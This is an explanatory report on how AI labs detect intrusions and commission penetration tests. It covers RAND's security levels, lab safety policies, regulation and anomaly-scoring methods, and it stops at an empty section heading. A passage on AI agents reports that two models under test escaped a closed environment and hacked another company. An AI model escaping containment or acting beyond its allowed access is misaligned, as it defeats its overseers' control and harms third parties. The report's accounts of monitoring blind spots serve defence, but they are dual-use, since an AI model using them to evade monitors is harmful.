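# Intrusion detection and external penetration testing at AI labs

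## What does an AI lab have to protect, and from whom?

Intrusion detection means monitoring computers, networks and accounts for signs that someone has broken in or is misusing their access. Penetration testing means trying to break into the same systems, with permission, and reporting any weaknesses found. Businesses of every kind use both, including AI labs, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable AI models. How well the two methods protect a lab depends on what an intruder wants and how much time, money and skill the intruder has to get it.

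### What there is to steal

A lab's most valuable single asset is usually a set of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training is expensive, and nearly all of what that money buys is stored in one collection of files. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American policy research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a finished model costs under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training, but still needs chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the layout of its network, which an attacker might be able to work out from the weights.

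A lab cannot recall stolen weights the way it can cancel a stolen password or cut off a customer who misuses its service. Anyone with a copy can run it on any suitable hardware without the lab's knowledge. They can also strip out the safety training that the lab added before release, as Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, pointed out in a talk on protecting data centres and weights. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. The press reports behind that count concern a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. The defender's one natural advantage is that a leading model's weights fill terabytes, which makes them slower to copy and easier to monitor than a document.

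Training methods are much less bulky than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up, covers the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, which many people in the field call algorithmic secrets. From 2012 to 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, while a stolen training recipe can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

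Such secrets are also scattered. The same recipe may be in source code, a design document, chat messages and the heads of a dozen researchers, and some of the most valuable ideas fit into a few sentences. Experts at RAND's workshop thought that even the attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. In a current criminal case, federal prosecutors allege that a former OpenAI engineer hid a recording device inside toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. According to a court filing, he had a one-way ticket out of the country (Constantin, 2026, *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*). The charge is unproven, but a recorder that never connects to the company's network would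 leave no trace in the network's logs.

Credentials are the passwords, access tokens and cryptographic keys that people and programs use to prove who they are. Intruders usually steal them to get at something else. Customer data includes the questions and documents that people and companies send to a model, so its theft harms them as well as the lab. Research clusters, the thousands of linked chips on which labs train and test models, attract intruders who want to use their computing time or tamper with a training run. Thiergart expects the incentive for sabotage to grow steeply as the gap between rival countries closes. She warns that even covert sabotage, whose effects may be gradual at first, could set a country's AI effort back substantially.

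Cluster designs are also a target for theft. Prosecutors said at the trial of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, that he moved more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI data centres to a personal cloud account over roughly a year. A jury found him guilty in January 2026. The judge later threw out the economic espionage conviction for lack of evidence but let seven counts of trade-secret theft stand, and sentenced him to just under a year in prison, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

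### Grades of attacker and grades of defence

Most people now describe these threats using terms from RAND's 2024 report. Its team interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and the labs, then listed 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting at model weights, in nine categories. Several categories apply to any organization: running malicious code, stealing or guessing credentials, breaking the access control system, or bypassing it by finding a less well-guarded copy of the data. Others are specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers. The rest include tapping cables, entering buildings, tampering with a supplier's products, and human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and placing job candidates. Network monitoring software and external tests carried out over the internet each cover only part of this list.

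Attackers vary at least as much as their methods. RAND sorts their operations into five categories by operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and gives each a matching security level, SL1 to SL5.

| Grade | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget for the operation | Starting advantages | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | None | SL1 |
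| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own hacking infrastructure | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies; also insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure; insiders have fewer resources but real access | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state-backed groups, many intelligence agencies | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, ability to intercept communications | SL4 |
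| OC5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | Access and infrastructure built over decades | SL5 |

The grades are rough thresholds on a continuous scale, and each includes the abilities of those below it. Each level of defence likewise builds on the ones below. RAND says a system at SL3 "can likely thwart" crime syndicates or insiders, but only that one "could plausibly" claim a system at SL5 stops most top-priority state operations. Insiders share a grade with crime syndicates because defending against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap. A lab at SL2 has therefore not planned for insiders at all, though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks at that level.

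A "well-resourced attacker" is one at OC4 or OC5, and claims about such attackers apply to both grades unless one is specified. In practice, most are state-backed. The term excludes a crime syndicate with a million dollars and an employee who steals on his own account, as the evidence suggests Ding did. An employee whom a foreign intelligence service has bribed or planted counts as part of that service's operation.

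RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. It cites a *Washington Post* report that American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, and an FBI director's testimony implying that China employs more than 175,000 hackers. But even the most advanced states reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets.

Labs do not publish where they stand on this scale. Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry task force on SL5, guessed in May 2025 that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and working towards SL3, with a few starting on parts of SL4. That informal estimate is now well over a year old. Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could both make full use of the most advanced AI systems and defend them against the most capable states. RAND listed measures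 for each level, and the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since begun to turn the highest level into requirements for data centres.

### How a break-in unfolds

Most intrusions take time and follow a rough order. The usual reference is ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' techniques maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. MITRE long divided an attack into fourteen stages, from reconnaissance to final damage. The April 2026 release split one of these, defence evasion, into stealth and impairing defences, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Six steps are enough to describe an attempt to steal a lab's weights.

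Suppose a researcher types her password into a convincing fake login page. An intruder gains entry by logging in as her, then installs a small program that reconnects after every restart. This program is a foothold, because changing her password no longer locks the intruder out. Her account cannot read the weights, so the intruder needs higher privileges, and might get them from an administrator's key that a colleague left in a script. The intruder uses the key for lateral movement, which means spreading from the first compromised machine to others, until one of them can reach the storage that holds the weights. The intruder then gathers the files in one place (collection) and sends them out of the protected network (egress).

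Prevention can act at every step. A login method that works only on the genuine page defeats the fake one, narrow permissions limit what a stolen account can reach, and a cap on outgoing traffic slows the removal of data. Detection relies on the traces each step leaves, such as a login from an unfamiliar place or an account that suddenly opens servers it has never used. Response means cutting off the affected machine, cancelling the credentials and closing the outgoing connection, and it can begin only after somebody notices the problem. The US cybersecurity agency CISA notes in *Credential Access (TA0006)* that intruders may move around with legitimate credentials and the operating system's own tools, which can be stealthier than bringing their own. This makes detection harder because each action resembles something an employee might do.

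Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry and the company discovering them. For many crimes, even a late discovery limits the damage, because the company can change its keys and warn its customers. Model weights can't be recovered once they have been copied out, so the company has to discover the intruder before the transfer finishes. An insider also has fewer steps to complete. Ding already had a valid account and access to the files, so he only had to collect them and move them out.

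### The vocabulary of detection and testing

Detection relies on telemetry, the records that machines, networks and accounts produce of events such as logins, programs starting, files opening and connections to other computers. On laptops and servers, much of it comes from endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which records activity on each computer, flags attacks and can isolate the machine. Some detection rules look for a signature, a fixed pattern that identifies a known attack. Anomaly detection raises an alarm when activity departs from a learned or defined picture of normal, so it may catch attacks that nobody has catalogued, including those that use a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker when the attacker exploits it. Defenders can also set a tripwire, a decoy file, account or credential that no legitimate user should touch.

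All of these produce alerts, notices that something may be wrong. Security staff then triage the alerts, deciding which to investigate and how urgently. The false positive rate is the share of harmless events that raise an alert, while precision is the share of alerts caused by real attacks. A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

Looking for weaknesses before an intruder does takes several forms, and companies often mix up their names:

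- A vulnerability scan is an automated check of systems against a list of known flaws. It is cheap and quick, and it does not show what an attacker could do with the flaws.
- In a penetration test, people try to break in within an agreed scope and time, and report the weaknesses they find. A retest later checks that the lab has fixed them.
- A red team exercise simulates an attack with a goal, such as reaching the weights. It is usually covert, because it also tests whether the defenders notice and respond.
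- A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find and report flaws. The company does not choose who looks, or when.

Penetration tests and red team exercises may both start from an assumed breach, with the testers already inside as if an earlier defence had failed.

### Why a lab is harder to watch than a bank

Banks also hold things that states and criminals want, and they have used all of these methods for decades. But much of a bank's computing is repetitive. Payments pass through the same systems every day, and staff in a given job use much the same programs from month to month, so a departure from routine can be a sign of an intrusion.

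Research is less routine, because a large lab may run thousands of short-lived jobs on shared clusters, each using different code and data. Training jobs save copies of the weights as they run, and engineers move those copies between machines for testing, so very large internal transfers can be normal. RAND lists five settings in which a lab may have to protect weights, from training and research to public services and hardware on a customer's own premises. Thiergart added that some researchers still kept weights on their laptops in 2025. A commercial model must also stay reachable online, so the lab can't use the simplest defence, which is to disconnect it.

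Labs' software changes quickly, and Nevo puts the codebases of leading labs at up to billions of lines. Most AI development depends on open-source packages, and an attacker who plants malicious code in one of them can reach every lab that installs it. Many labs rent computing from cloud providers. RAND acknowledges that this gives them good basic protection, but the provider then holds some of the telemetry and handles some of the defence.

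AI agents create a difficulty that few banks have faced on the same scale. In these programs, a model plans a task, then writes and runs code, often with an employee's permissions and far faster than the employee could. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant with broad access might reveal restricted information to staff who aren't authorised to see it. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Models Escaped and Hacked a Company in Cybersecurity Test Gone Wrong*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two models under test had broken out of a closed environment, reached the internet and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Thiergart had argued a year earlier that labs should treat their own AI systems as a new kind of insider. When staff triaging alerts see a burst of strange commands from a valid account, the source may now be an intruder, a colleague's agent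 doing its assigned task, or an agent that has exceeded its task.

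## What do standards, laws and the labs themselves say should be done?

RAND (2024) gives the fullest public list of security measures for an AI lab, with a benchmark for each of its five security levels. RAND says the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and a lab is free to depart from them. They have still become the common reference, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind both cite them in their safety policies.

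### RAND's measures, level by level

The table picks out the measures that bear on monitoring and testing, and each row adds to those above it.

| Level | Monitoring | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | A log of which account opened the weights and when; commercial antivirus and firewall | The lab's own team looks for flaws at least once a year |
| SL2 | A record of every sensitive interaction, which staff can add to but not edit; a block on stray copies of the weights, or regular searches for them | Mandatory external reviews; a bug bounty |
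| SL3 | Continuous automated anomaly detection; people also watch sensitive interactions; frequent searches for signs of compromise; decoys | Ongoing penetration tests, including of buildings; an elite external red team |
| SL4 | Anomaly detection and alerts across all the monitoring logs, with hardware protecting the logs themselves | Automated and manual attempts to get the weights out; testers with experience of intelligence agencies |
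| SL5 | The same, around a completely isolated network | A standing search for unknown flaws, including zero-days |

RAND uses "sensitive interactions" to mean direct access to the weights, to code that can reach them, and to any code or settings that the weights' security depends on.

RAND first calls for anomaly detection and continuous penetration testing at SL3, the level meant to defend against crime syndicates and insiders. It says the red team should be external and well funded, see the system's design and source code, and test what a malicious employee could do. A short annual test of a lab's website is much closer to SL2.

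Above SL3, most of the added protection comes from measures other than intrusion detection and penetration testing. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, along with hardware limits on output and increasing isolation of the weights. It also asks an SL4 lab to shrink the exposed part of its systems until staff can harden, monitor and penetration test all of it. Shrinking it first is sensible because testers can examine a small interface thoroughly but can only sample a very large codebase.

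The table's SL4 and SL5 rows deserve less confidence than its SL1 and SL2 rows, about which RAND's experts largely agreed. On SL4 and SL5, some experts thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND also warns that strength in one area cannot make up for a gap in another, so a lab with poorly guarded buildings is still exposed even if it does well on a network test.

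RAND's 2026 follow-up extends the five levels to algorithmic secrets. It describes what each level of protection would involve and leaves the choice of level to the lab.

### The draft standard for SL5

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft dated March 2026, adds instructions for AI data centres to selected controls from NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, although the drafters note that contributors do not necessarily endorse it. Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and custom chip features, so that labs could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 if they chose to.

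To prevent theft, the drafters rely first on hardware that limits how fast data can leave the enclosures holding the weights. They want this limit to hold "even if other mechanisms are bypassed or detection fails". In addition, they say labs should track outgoing traffic, compare it with normal patterns and look for data hidden inside innocent-looking files. Labs should also monitor staff more closely as their access grows, from periodic checks for ordinary employees to intensive monitoring of the people who handle weights.

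The draft requires labs to run exfiltration tests, in which someone deliberately tries to get protected data out, but lets each lab decide how often. It doesn't require penetration testing. This omission probably reflects the draft's narrow scope, since NIST's catalogue includes such a requirement and the drafters expect labs to also adopt most controls from existing high-security baselines. This version also has no measures specific to misaligned or compromised AI models, although the drafters treat such models as a kind of insider threat. That gap is harder to dismiss after the escapes of July 2026.

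### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic grades its protections on its own scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which requires stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. Version 2.2 of its main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), took effect on 14 May 2025. The policy's ASL-3 Security Standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

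The policy's standard covers attacks by criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate espionage teams and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the ability to build new attacks from zero-days. In RAND's terms, the standard leaves out most of what OC4 and OC5 attackers would do. Anthropic left protection against state-level theft to ASL-4, a later standard that the policy did not yet specify.

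ASL-3 also covers fewer insiders than RAND's SL3. Anthropic promised robust controls against "basic" insiders, meaning people without access to systems that process the weights. The standard excludes "sophisticated" insiders, meaning anyone who has such access or can request it for a limited time. RAND's SL3 covers disgruntled employees without excluding those who have such access.

Under its policy, Anthropic expects its monitoring to include log management, tracking of important systems and traps for intruders. It must also "develop plans" to assess the security programme and report the findings to management. It expects those plans to include independent validation of its risk assessment, an audit of a sample of controls to see whether they work, and periodic, broadly scoped tests by outside red-teamers who are renowned in the industry and have done well in competitions. This description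 of a tester is more demanding than most companies publish, but the policy sets no interval between tests and no deadline for fixing what they find.

Anthropic activated the standard that same month, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed ASL-3 protection and described the step as precautionary. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new controls. Software collects security events centrally, analyses them automatically and raises alerts on anomalous activity. Other tools monitor the network for intruders, and decoys are set up for anyone who gets in. An employee who wants access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get time-limited approval from a second person. These rules also leave less activity to monitor, since few people should be accessing the weights at any moment.

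Anthropic disclosed some weaknesses. It said its software controls on employee devices block "less sophisticated malware", and it listed the need to reduce "exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its unfinished work. It also planned to bring in outside experts more often, including for penetration tests. Security and related roles made up 5.2 per cent of staff, and Anthropic had expected to need 5 to 10 per cent. In its public announcement, it called its limits on outgoing data "preliminary" and promised better protection against sophisticated insiders. An outside audit of the initial design had produced "important suggestions" for improvement, but Anthropic did not publish these or any penetration test findings.

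Version 2.2 committed Anthropic to act if it failed to meet the standard and could not put equivalent interim measures in place. It would delete the weights of the model concerned and pause the training of comparable or stronger models until its security met the standard. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, comprehensively rewrites the policy around what Anthropic calls Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. It dropped the pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This weakens the strong commercial incentive to fix inadequate security that the earlier policy created by requiring Anthropic to stop training.

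### OpenAI and the other developers

OpenAI has disclosed more than most labs about who tests its network by simulating attacks. In *Security on the path to AGI*, a March 2025 post, it said that it was using its own AI to detect and respond to threats, and that SpecterOps, an American security firm, was running continuous simulated attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems. SpecterOps (2026) has since listed OpenAI among the organisations where it has worked with red teams and defenders. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for models with dangerous capabilities, adds round-the-clock monitoring and regular third-party audits for models it rates as High risk.

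Later accounts give less detail. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reproduces the company's outline of a layered defence, which covers access controls, infrastructure hardening, egress controls and monitoring in a single line. The outline also mentions "end-to-end red teaming" by outside specialists. OpenAI's *strengthening cyber resilience* explains that these teams try to get past its safety mitigations as a well-resourced adversary might. They mainly check whether someone could misuse the models rather than test the company's network, so their results provide little evidence about whether someone could steal the models. OpenAI's *defense factory playbook* recommends that other organisations use AI agents to fix vulnerabilities continuously.

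The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework ties its security recommendations to RAND's security levels (SLs). It recommends roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. RAND's SL3 includes continuous testing by outsiders, so meeting that target should involve such testing.

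An outsider can learn less from the remaining frameworks. In its August 2025 framework, xAI aims to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models, a target close to Anthropic's. Meta promised in February 2025 to protect its most dangerous models from hacking and theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable, qualifications that could let Meta do much less. Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks in the same month and rely on the security programmes they already run for their cloud businesses.

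### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to requiring monitoring and testing. Its AI Act obliges companies with the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity, and the Code of Practice of July 2025 gives them a way to show compliance. A company that signs the code must state which attackers its security is meant to stop, including at least outside non-state groups and insiders. An appendix lists suitable measures, including EDR or network intrusion detection, a team to handle alerts, regular red teaming, and outside reviews where the company lacks expertise. Signatories may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives.

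Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code, and xAI signed its safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, but the AI Act still applies to it. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026 and sent requests for information on security that month. The Commission can therefore ask a lab what its testers found, although the public may never see the answer.

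American state laws rely more on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering, and how it uses third parties to assess its safeguards. The law does not prescribe anomaly detection or penetration testing, and companies may redact details to protect their cybersecurity or trade secrets. A company must report theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury, so covert copying by a foreign intelligence service might never count as one.

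New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law but gives labs 72 hours to report incidents, instead of California's usual 15 days. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual audits from 2028.

Federal law has no comparable requirement. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, so a company that ignored it would break a public promise without breaking the law.

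### What an outsider can verify

Penetration test reports are normally confidential because they describe how to break into a company and may list weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet. RAND accepts that labs hold security information they cannot responsibly publish. It also argues that a purely internal process is a problem when a security failure could harm people outside the company, because one team's unusual view of the risks then affects everyone. To address some of that concern without helping attackers, a lab could publish who tested it, when, what was in scope and whether a retest confirmed the fixes.

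Customers usually see certificates instead. Anthropic reports four, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. For SOC 2 Type 2, an independent auditor examines whether a company's controls were suitably designed and operated as described over a period of months. ISO 27001 certifies that the company has a working system for managing security risks. These audits can expose a company that ignores its own policies, but they don't require the auditor to try to break in. For instance, an auditor may confirm that staff reviewed a sample of alerts on time without learning whether a skilled attacker would have set off an alert. RAND's benchmarks for SL3 and above include compliance with government security standards, but as one item among dozens.

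The independence of the testers is also hard to judge from outside. In April 2026 OpenAI included SpecterOps in the first group of companies in a programme that gives verified defenders access to its models for cybersecurity work. Two months later SpecterOps (2026) announced another partnership, to bring OpenAI's technology to its own customers. A firm with this kind of relationship has a commercial reason not to embarrass its client. There is no public evidence that SpecterOps has softened a finding, and long familiarity with a client's systems can make a test more thorough. But because the reports are confidential, outsiders cannot tell which effect is stronger.

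Labs also largely decide for themselves whether they have met their own standards. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, staff wrote a report on the safeguards, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, made the final decision. These two then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, and had to renew their own approval at least once a year. Staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously. The SL5 draft would likewise let a company's own chief security officer or site security manager certify its buildings. The draft lists as an open question whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

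### The dispute over ASL-3

Anthropic published more about its security than most of its rivals, and critics used that detail to argue that it had not kept its word. Their first complaint was about the timing of a policy change on 14 May 2025. The policy had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but version 2.2 excluded all insiders with access to systems that process the weights. Eight days later, Anthropic announced that it had put ASL-3 into effect. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, publicly accused the company of quietly weakening the requirement at the last minute so that it could meet it.

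Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that Anthropic was probably in breach of its own security policy. The policy promises protection from corporate espionage teams and requires the company to document how models will meet the same criteria on a partner's premises. Anthropic runs its models in data centres that belong to Amazon and Google, among others. Habryka reasoned that an espionage team working for one of these hosts, with control over the buildings and machines, could probably copy the models' weights. He had no evidence that any host had tried, and his argument rests on what such a team could do.

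Jason Clinton, a senior security executive at Anthropic, replied briefly that the May revision had dealt with the concern by excluding sophisticated insiders. The company's published documents also support its side. In the policy, Anthropic promises protection against "most" attackers' attempts but does not guarantee it against every team on the list. Anthropic also requires partners that host its models to maintain equivalent controls, including penetration tests, audit logs and protection against their own insiders. The company said from the start that its first version of ASL-3 would "almost certainly not be perfect".

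The disagreement is about whether people at a cloud provider count as a corporate espionage team, which the standard covers, or as sophisticated insiders, which it does not. Anthropic's definition of a sophisticated insider refers to access to the systems that process the weights and does not specify an employer. But the definition appears in a footnote to the words "internal employees", which suggests it means Anthropic's own staff. Under Anthropic's policy, its Responsible Scaling Officer was responsible for settling such questions of interpretation.

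## How does automated detection pick out an intruder?

An automated alert starts as a record of an event on one machine. When a program signs in to a storage server, for example, the server logs the time, the account and the machine that made the request. Another program forwards the log entry to a central store and converts it to a common format. Detection software then compares the entry with rules, past activity and entries from other machines, and if it finds something suspicious, it raises an alert for an analyst to triage. Many companies do this in a security information and event management system (SIEM), which also stores the logs and makes them searchable.

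A fault anywhere along this route can hide an intrusion. *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, a 2024 guide by Australia's cyber security centre and agencies from eight other countries, warns that intruders delete or alter logs on machines they control, so companies should send copies elsewhere. It also warns that the SIEM is an attractive target. Late log entries delay alerts, and clocks that disagree make it hard to put events in order. Companies also delete logs too soon. It can take up to 18 months to discover an incident, and some malicious software stays on a network for 70 to 200 days before it does obvious harm.

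### What the sensors record

| Source | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Network flow records | Which machines communicated, when, and how many bytes they exchanged | The content, and which program or person was responsible |
| DNS queries, the lookups that turn a site's name into a numerical address | The outside names that machines tried to reach | Connections straight to a numerical address, and lookups through an outside encrypted service |
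| EDR | Programs, commands, opened files and connections on each computer | Machines that don't run it, including many network devices |
| Cloud identity logs | Sign-ins, new accounts, changes to permissions | Whether the person using a key is its rightful owner |
| Cloud storage logs | Who listed, read or changed which file, and from where | What happened to a copy afterwards |
| The cluster's control plane, the software that assigns jobs to machines | Who submitted a job, where it ran, what permissions it requested | What the code did once it was running |

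The Australian guide ranks log sources by how likely an intruder is to target them and how much damage would follow. Critical systems and data come first, staff computers tenth and DNS thirteenth. For a lab, that puts the storage holding the weights at the top. Some detailed records depend on a setting. Several storage alerts work only while a particular feature is on, according to AWS's *GuardDuty S3 Protection finding types*, part of the manual for a detection service Amazon sells to its cloud customers.

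Encryption limits what a lab can learn from network traffic alone. A network sensor can usually still record addresses, timing and the number of bytes, but can't distinguish a checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) from a large video. A lab can send outgoing traffic through a gateway that decrypts, inspects and re-encrypts it. This works only for programs that accept the gateway's certificate, and an intruder who takes over the gateway could read everyone's traffic. EDR avoids the problem by recording which program opened which file before the traffic is encrypted. If an intruder encrypts the checkpoint before sending it, the gateway can inspect only scrambled data, but EDR may have recorded the encryption program starting.

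Research clusters have further blind spots. When an engineer opens a command line inside a running job, the control plane typically records that it was opened, but the lab needs another sensor to capture the commands. During training, machines often exchange data through network cards that write directly into another machine's memory. This traffic bypasses the operating system, so software that monitors ordinary connections misses it.

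### Signatures and behaviour rules

The simplest detection method looks for an exact match with a known signature, such as a malicious file's digital fingerprint, a string of code from a malicious program or the address of a server that criminals have used. Amazon's service raises a high-severity alert when someone lists stored files from a known malicious address, and a medium-severity one when the request comes from a machine running Kali Linux, a system popular with both penetration testers and attackers. Signatures take little computing power to check, and an analyst can see at once what matched. But attackers can easily avoid them, because changing a single character of a malicious file gives it a new fingerprint, and a newly rented server has no record of criminal use.

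A behaviour rule detects an action regardless of the tool used. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that has targeted critical infrastructure since 2021, relies almost entirely on programs that come with Windows, so there is little malicious software to detect. ASD's ACSC and its partners report that the group uses one of these programs to copy the database that holds the usernames and scrambled passwords for a company's whole network. A rule can raise an alert whenever anything except the approved backup program copies that database.

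ATT&CK, the catalogue of intruders' techniques, now helps defenders write such rules too. In the October 2025 release, MITRE replaced its general notes on detection with "detection strategies". Each strategy covers one technique and usually has one to three "analytics", which describe what to look for on a given platform and which logs to use. MITRE counts 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for business systems in the October 2026 release, with 703 strategies and 1,770 analytics. That release also adds techniques that involve AI. A lab can use the catalogue to find techniques for which it collects no useful logs. It still has to turn each description into a working rule, and the catalogue can't help with a technique that nobody has reported.

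### Scoring the unusual

Anomaly detection needs a baseline, a description of normal activity. Some departures from normal are easy to define in advance, such as an employee who signs in from Sydney and then from London an hour later. For most activity, software has to learn from past logs how likely each event is and give unlikely events a high score. One common score is the negative logarithm of the probability:

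score = −ln P(machine, given the account)

P is the estimated probability that the account's next login will go to that machine, and ln is the natural logarithm. An almost certain login scores close to zero, and each tenfold drop in probability adds about 2.3 to the score.

Suppose an account logged in 1,000 times last month, 900 of them to the server that schedules jobs. It has never used a particular storage server. Going by its own history alone, the probability of a visit there is zero and the score infinite, which would make every first visit look equally alarming. A simple correction is to take some account of what everyone else does:

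P = (n + 10q) / (N + 10)

Here n is the number of times this account has logged in to the machine, N is the account's total number of logins, and q is the machine's share of all accounts' logins. The 10 sets how much weight other accounts' logins get.

| Machine | n | q | P | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler | 900 | 20% | 0.893 | 0.11 |
| Storage server that many colleagues use | 0 | 5% | 0.0005 | 7.6 |
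| Server that almost nobody uses | 0 | 0.01% | 0.000001 | 13.8 |

If the lab sets the alert threshold at 10, only a visit to the third machine raises an alert.

Real networks need a correction like this because first visits are common. *Graph link prediction in computer networks using Poisson matrix factorisation* (2020) analysed logins at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. In the last 25 days of the data, 15 per cent of the pairings between an account and a destination machine were new (11,418 of 76,240), as were 24 per cent of the pairings between an account and the machine it signed in from. Yet *Link prediction in dynamic networks using random dot product graphs* (2019) found that only about 0.14 per cent of possible pairings occurred in 90 days of Los Alamos records.

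More elaborate models therefore use data from similar accounts. *Bayesian Models Applied to Cyber Security Anomaly Detection Problems* (2020) describes one adapted from online recommendation systems. The model gives every account and machine several hidden ratings, one of which might correspond to a department. If an account and a machine both rate highly for the same department, the model predicts many logins between them, even if none has happened yet. AWS claims that its own detector works similarly and can treat a user's first attempt at something as normal.

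A low probability can also be misleading. Suppose a scheduler spreads its jobs evenly over 2,000 machines. Each login has a probability of 1 in 2,000 and scores 7.6, the same as the first visit to the storage server above, although nothing unusual has happened. *Dynamically Modelling Heterogeneous Higher-Order Interactions for Malicious Behavior Detection in Event Logs* (2021) replaces the probability with a p-value, the combined probability of every outcome no more likely than the one observed. All the scheduler's choices are equally likely, so the p-value is 1 and the score falls to zero. The method averages these scores over the accounts and machines in an event, then compares the result only with events of the same type.

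Some newer detectors treat logs as text, using a language model trained on normal logs to predict each piece of an entry from the pieces before it. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) takes the average negative log-probability of those pieces and converts it into perplexity, a measure of how hard the entry was to predict. It classifies any entry with perplexity above a threshold as an attack. The model also receives earlier entries as context, since whether a command is normal may depend on what happened before it.

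*How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) applies the same kind of average to a whole day of one person's activity. Averages can hide a single strange action. If 200 events score 0.1 and one scores 13.8, the day's average is only 0.17. *Recurrent Neural Network Language Models for Open Vocabulary Event-Level Cyber Anomaly Detection* (2017) used the day's highest score instead and gave analysts a list with the strangest days at the top.

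A high value on any of these scores means that the model predicted the event badly, not that the event was malicious. The cause could be an employee changing teams. The models can also miss an intruder who was already inside during the period they learned from, because they treat that past activity as a baseline of innocent behavior.

### Tripwires

Tripwires don't need a baseline of normal activity, since any use of one is suspicious. A lab might leave a decoy key in a script, or put a decoy checkpoint with a tempting name among the real ones. The alert is easy to understand because it means someone used a key or opened a file that no job needs.

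The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) plans to test decoys on a national scale. Its targets are two million honeytokens (fake files, credentials and similar resources) and 200,000 simple decoys in cloud systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*. Ninety per cent of organisations prefer not to publicise their use of decoys. But some evidence suggests that attackers become less confident when they know a company uses decoys, so publicity may help defenders.

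Tripwires fail if an intruder knows which file to take and goes straight to it. Harmless software can also set them off, such as a backup program that copies every file. The lab then has to exempt that program, and an intruder who takes it over can open the decoys without raising an alert.

### Joining events into a path

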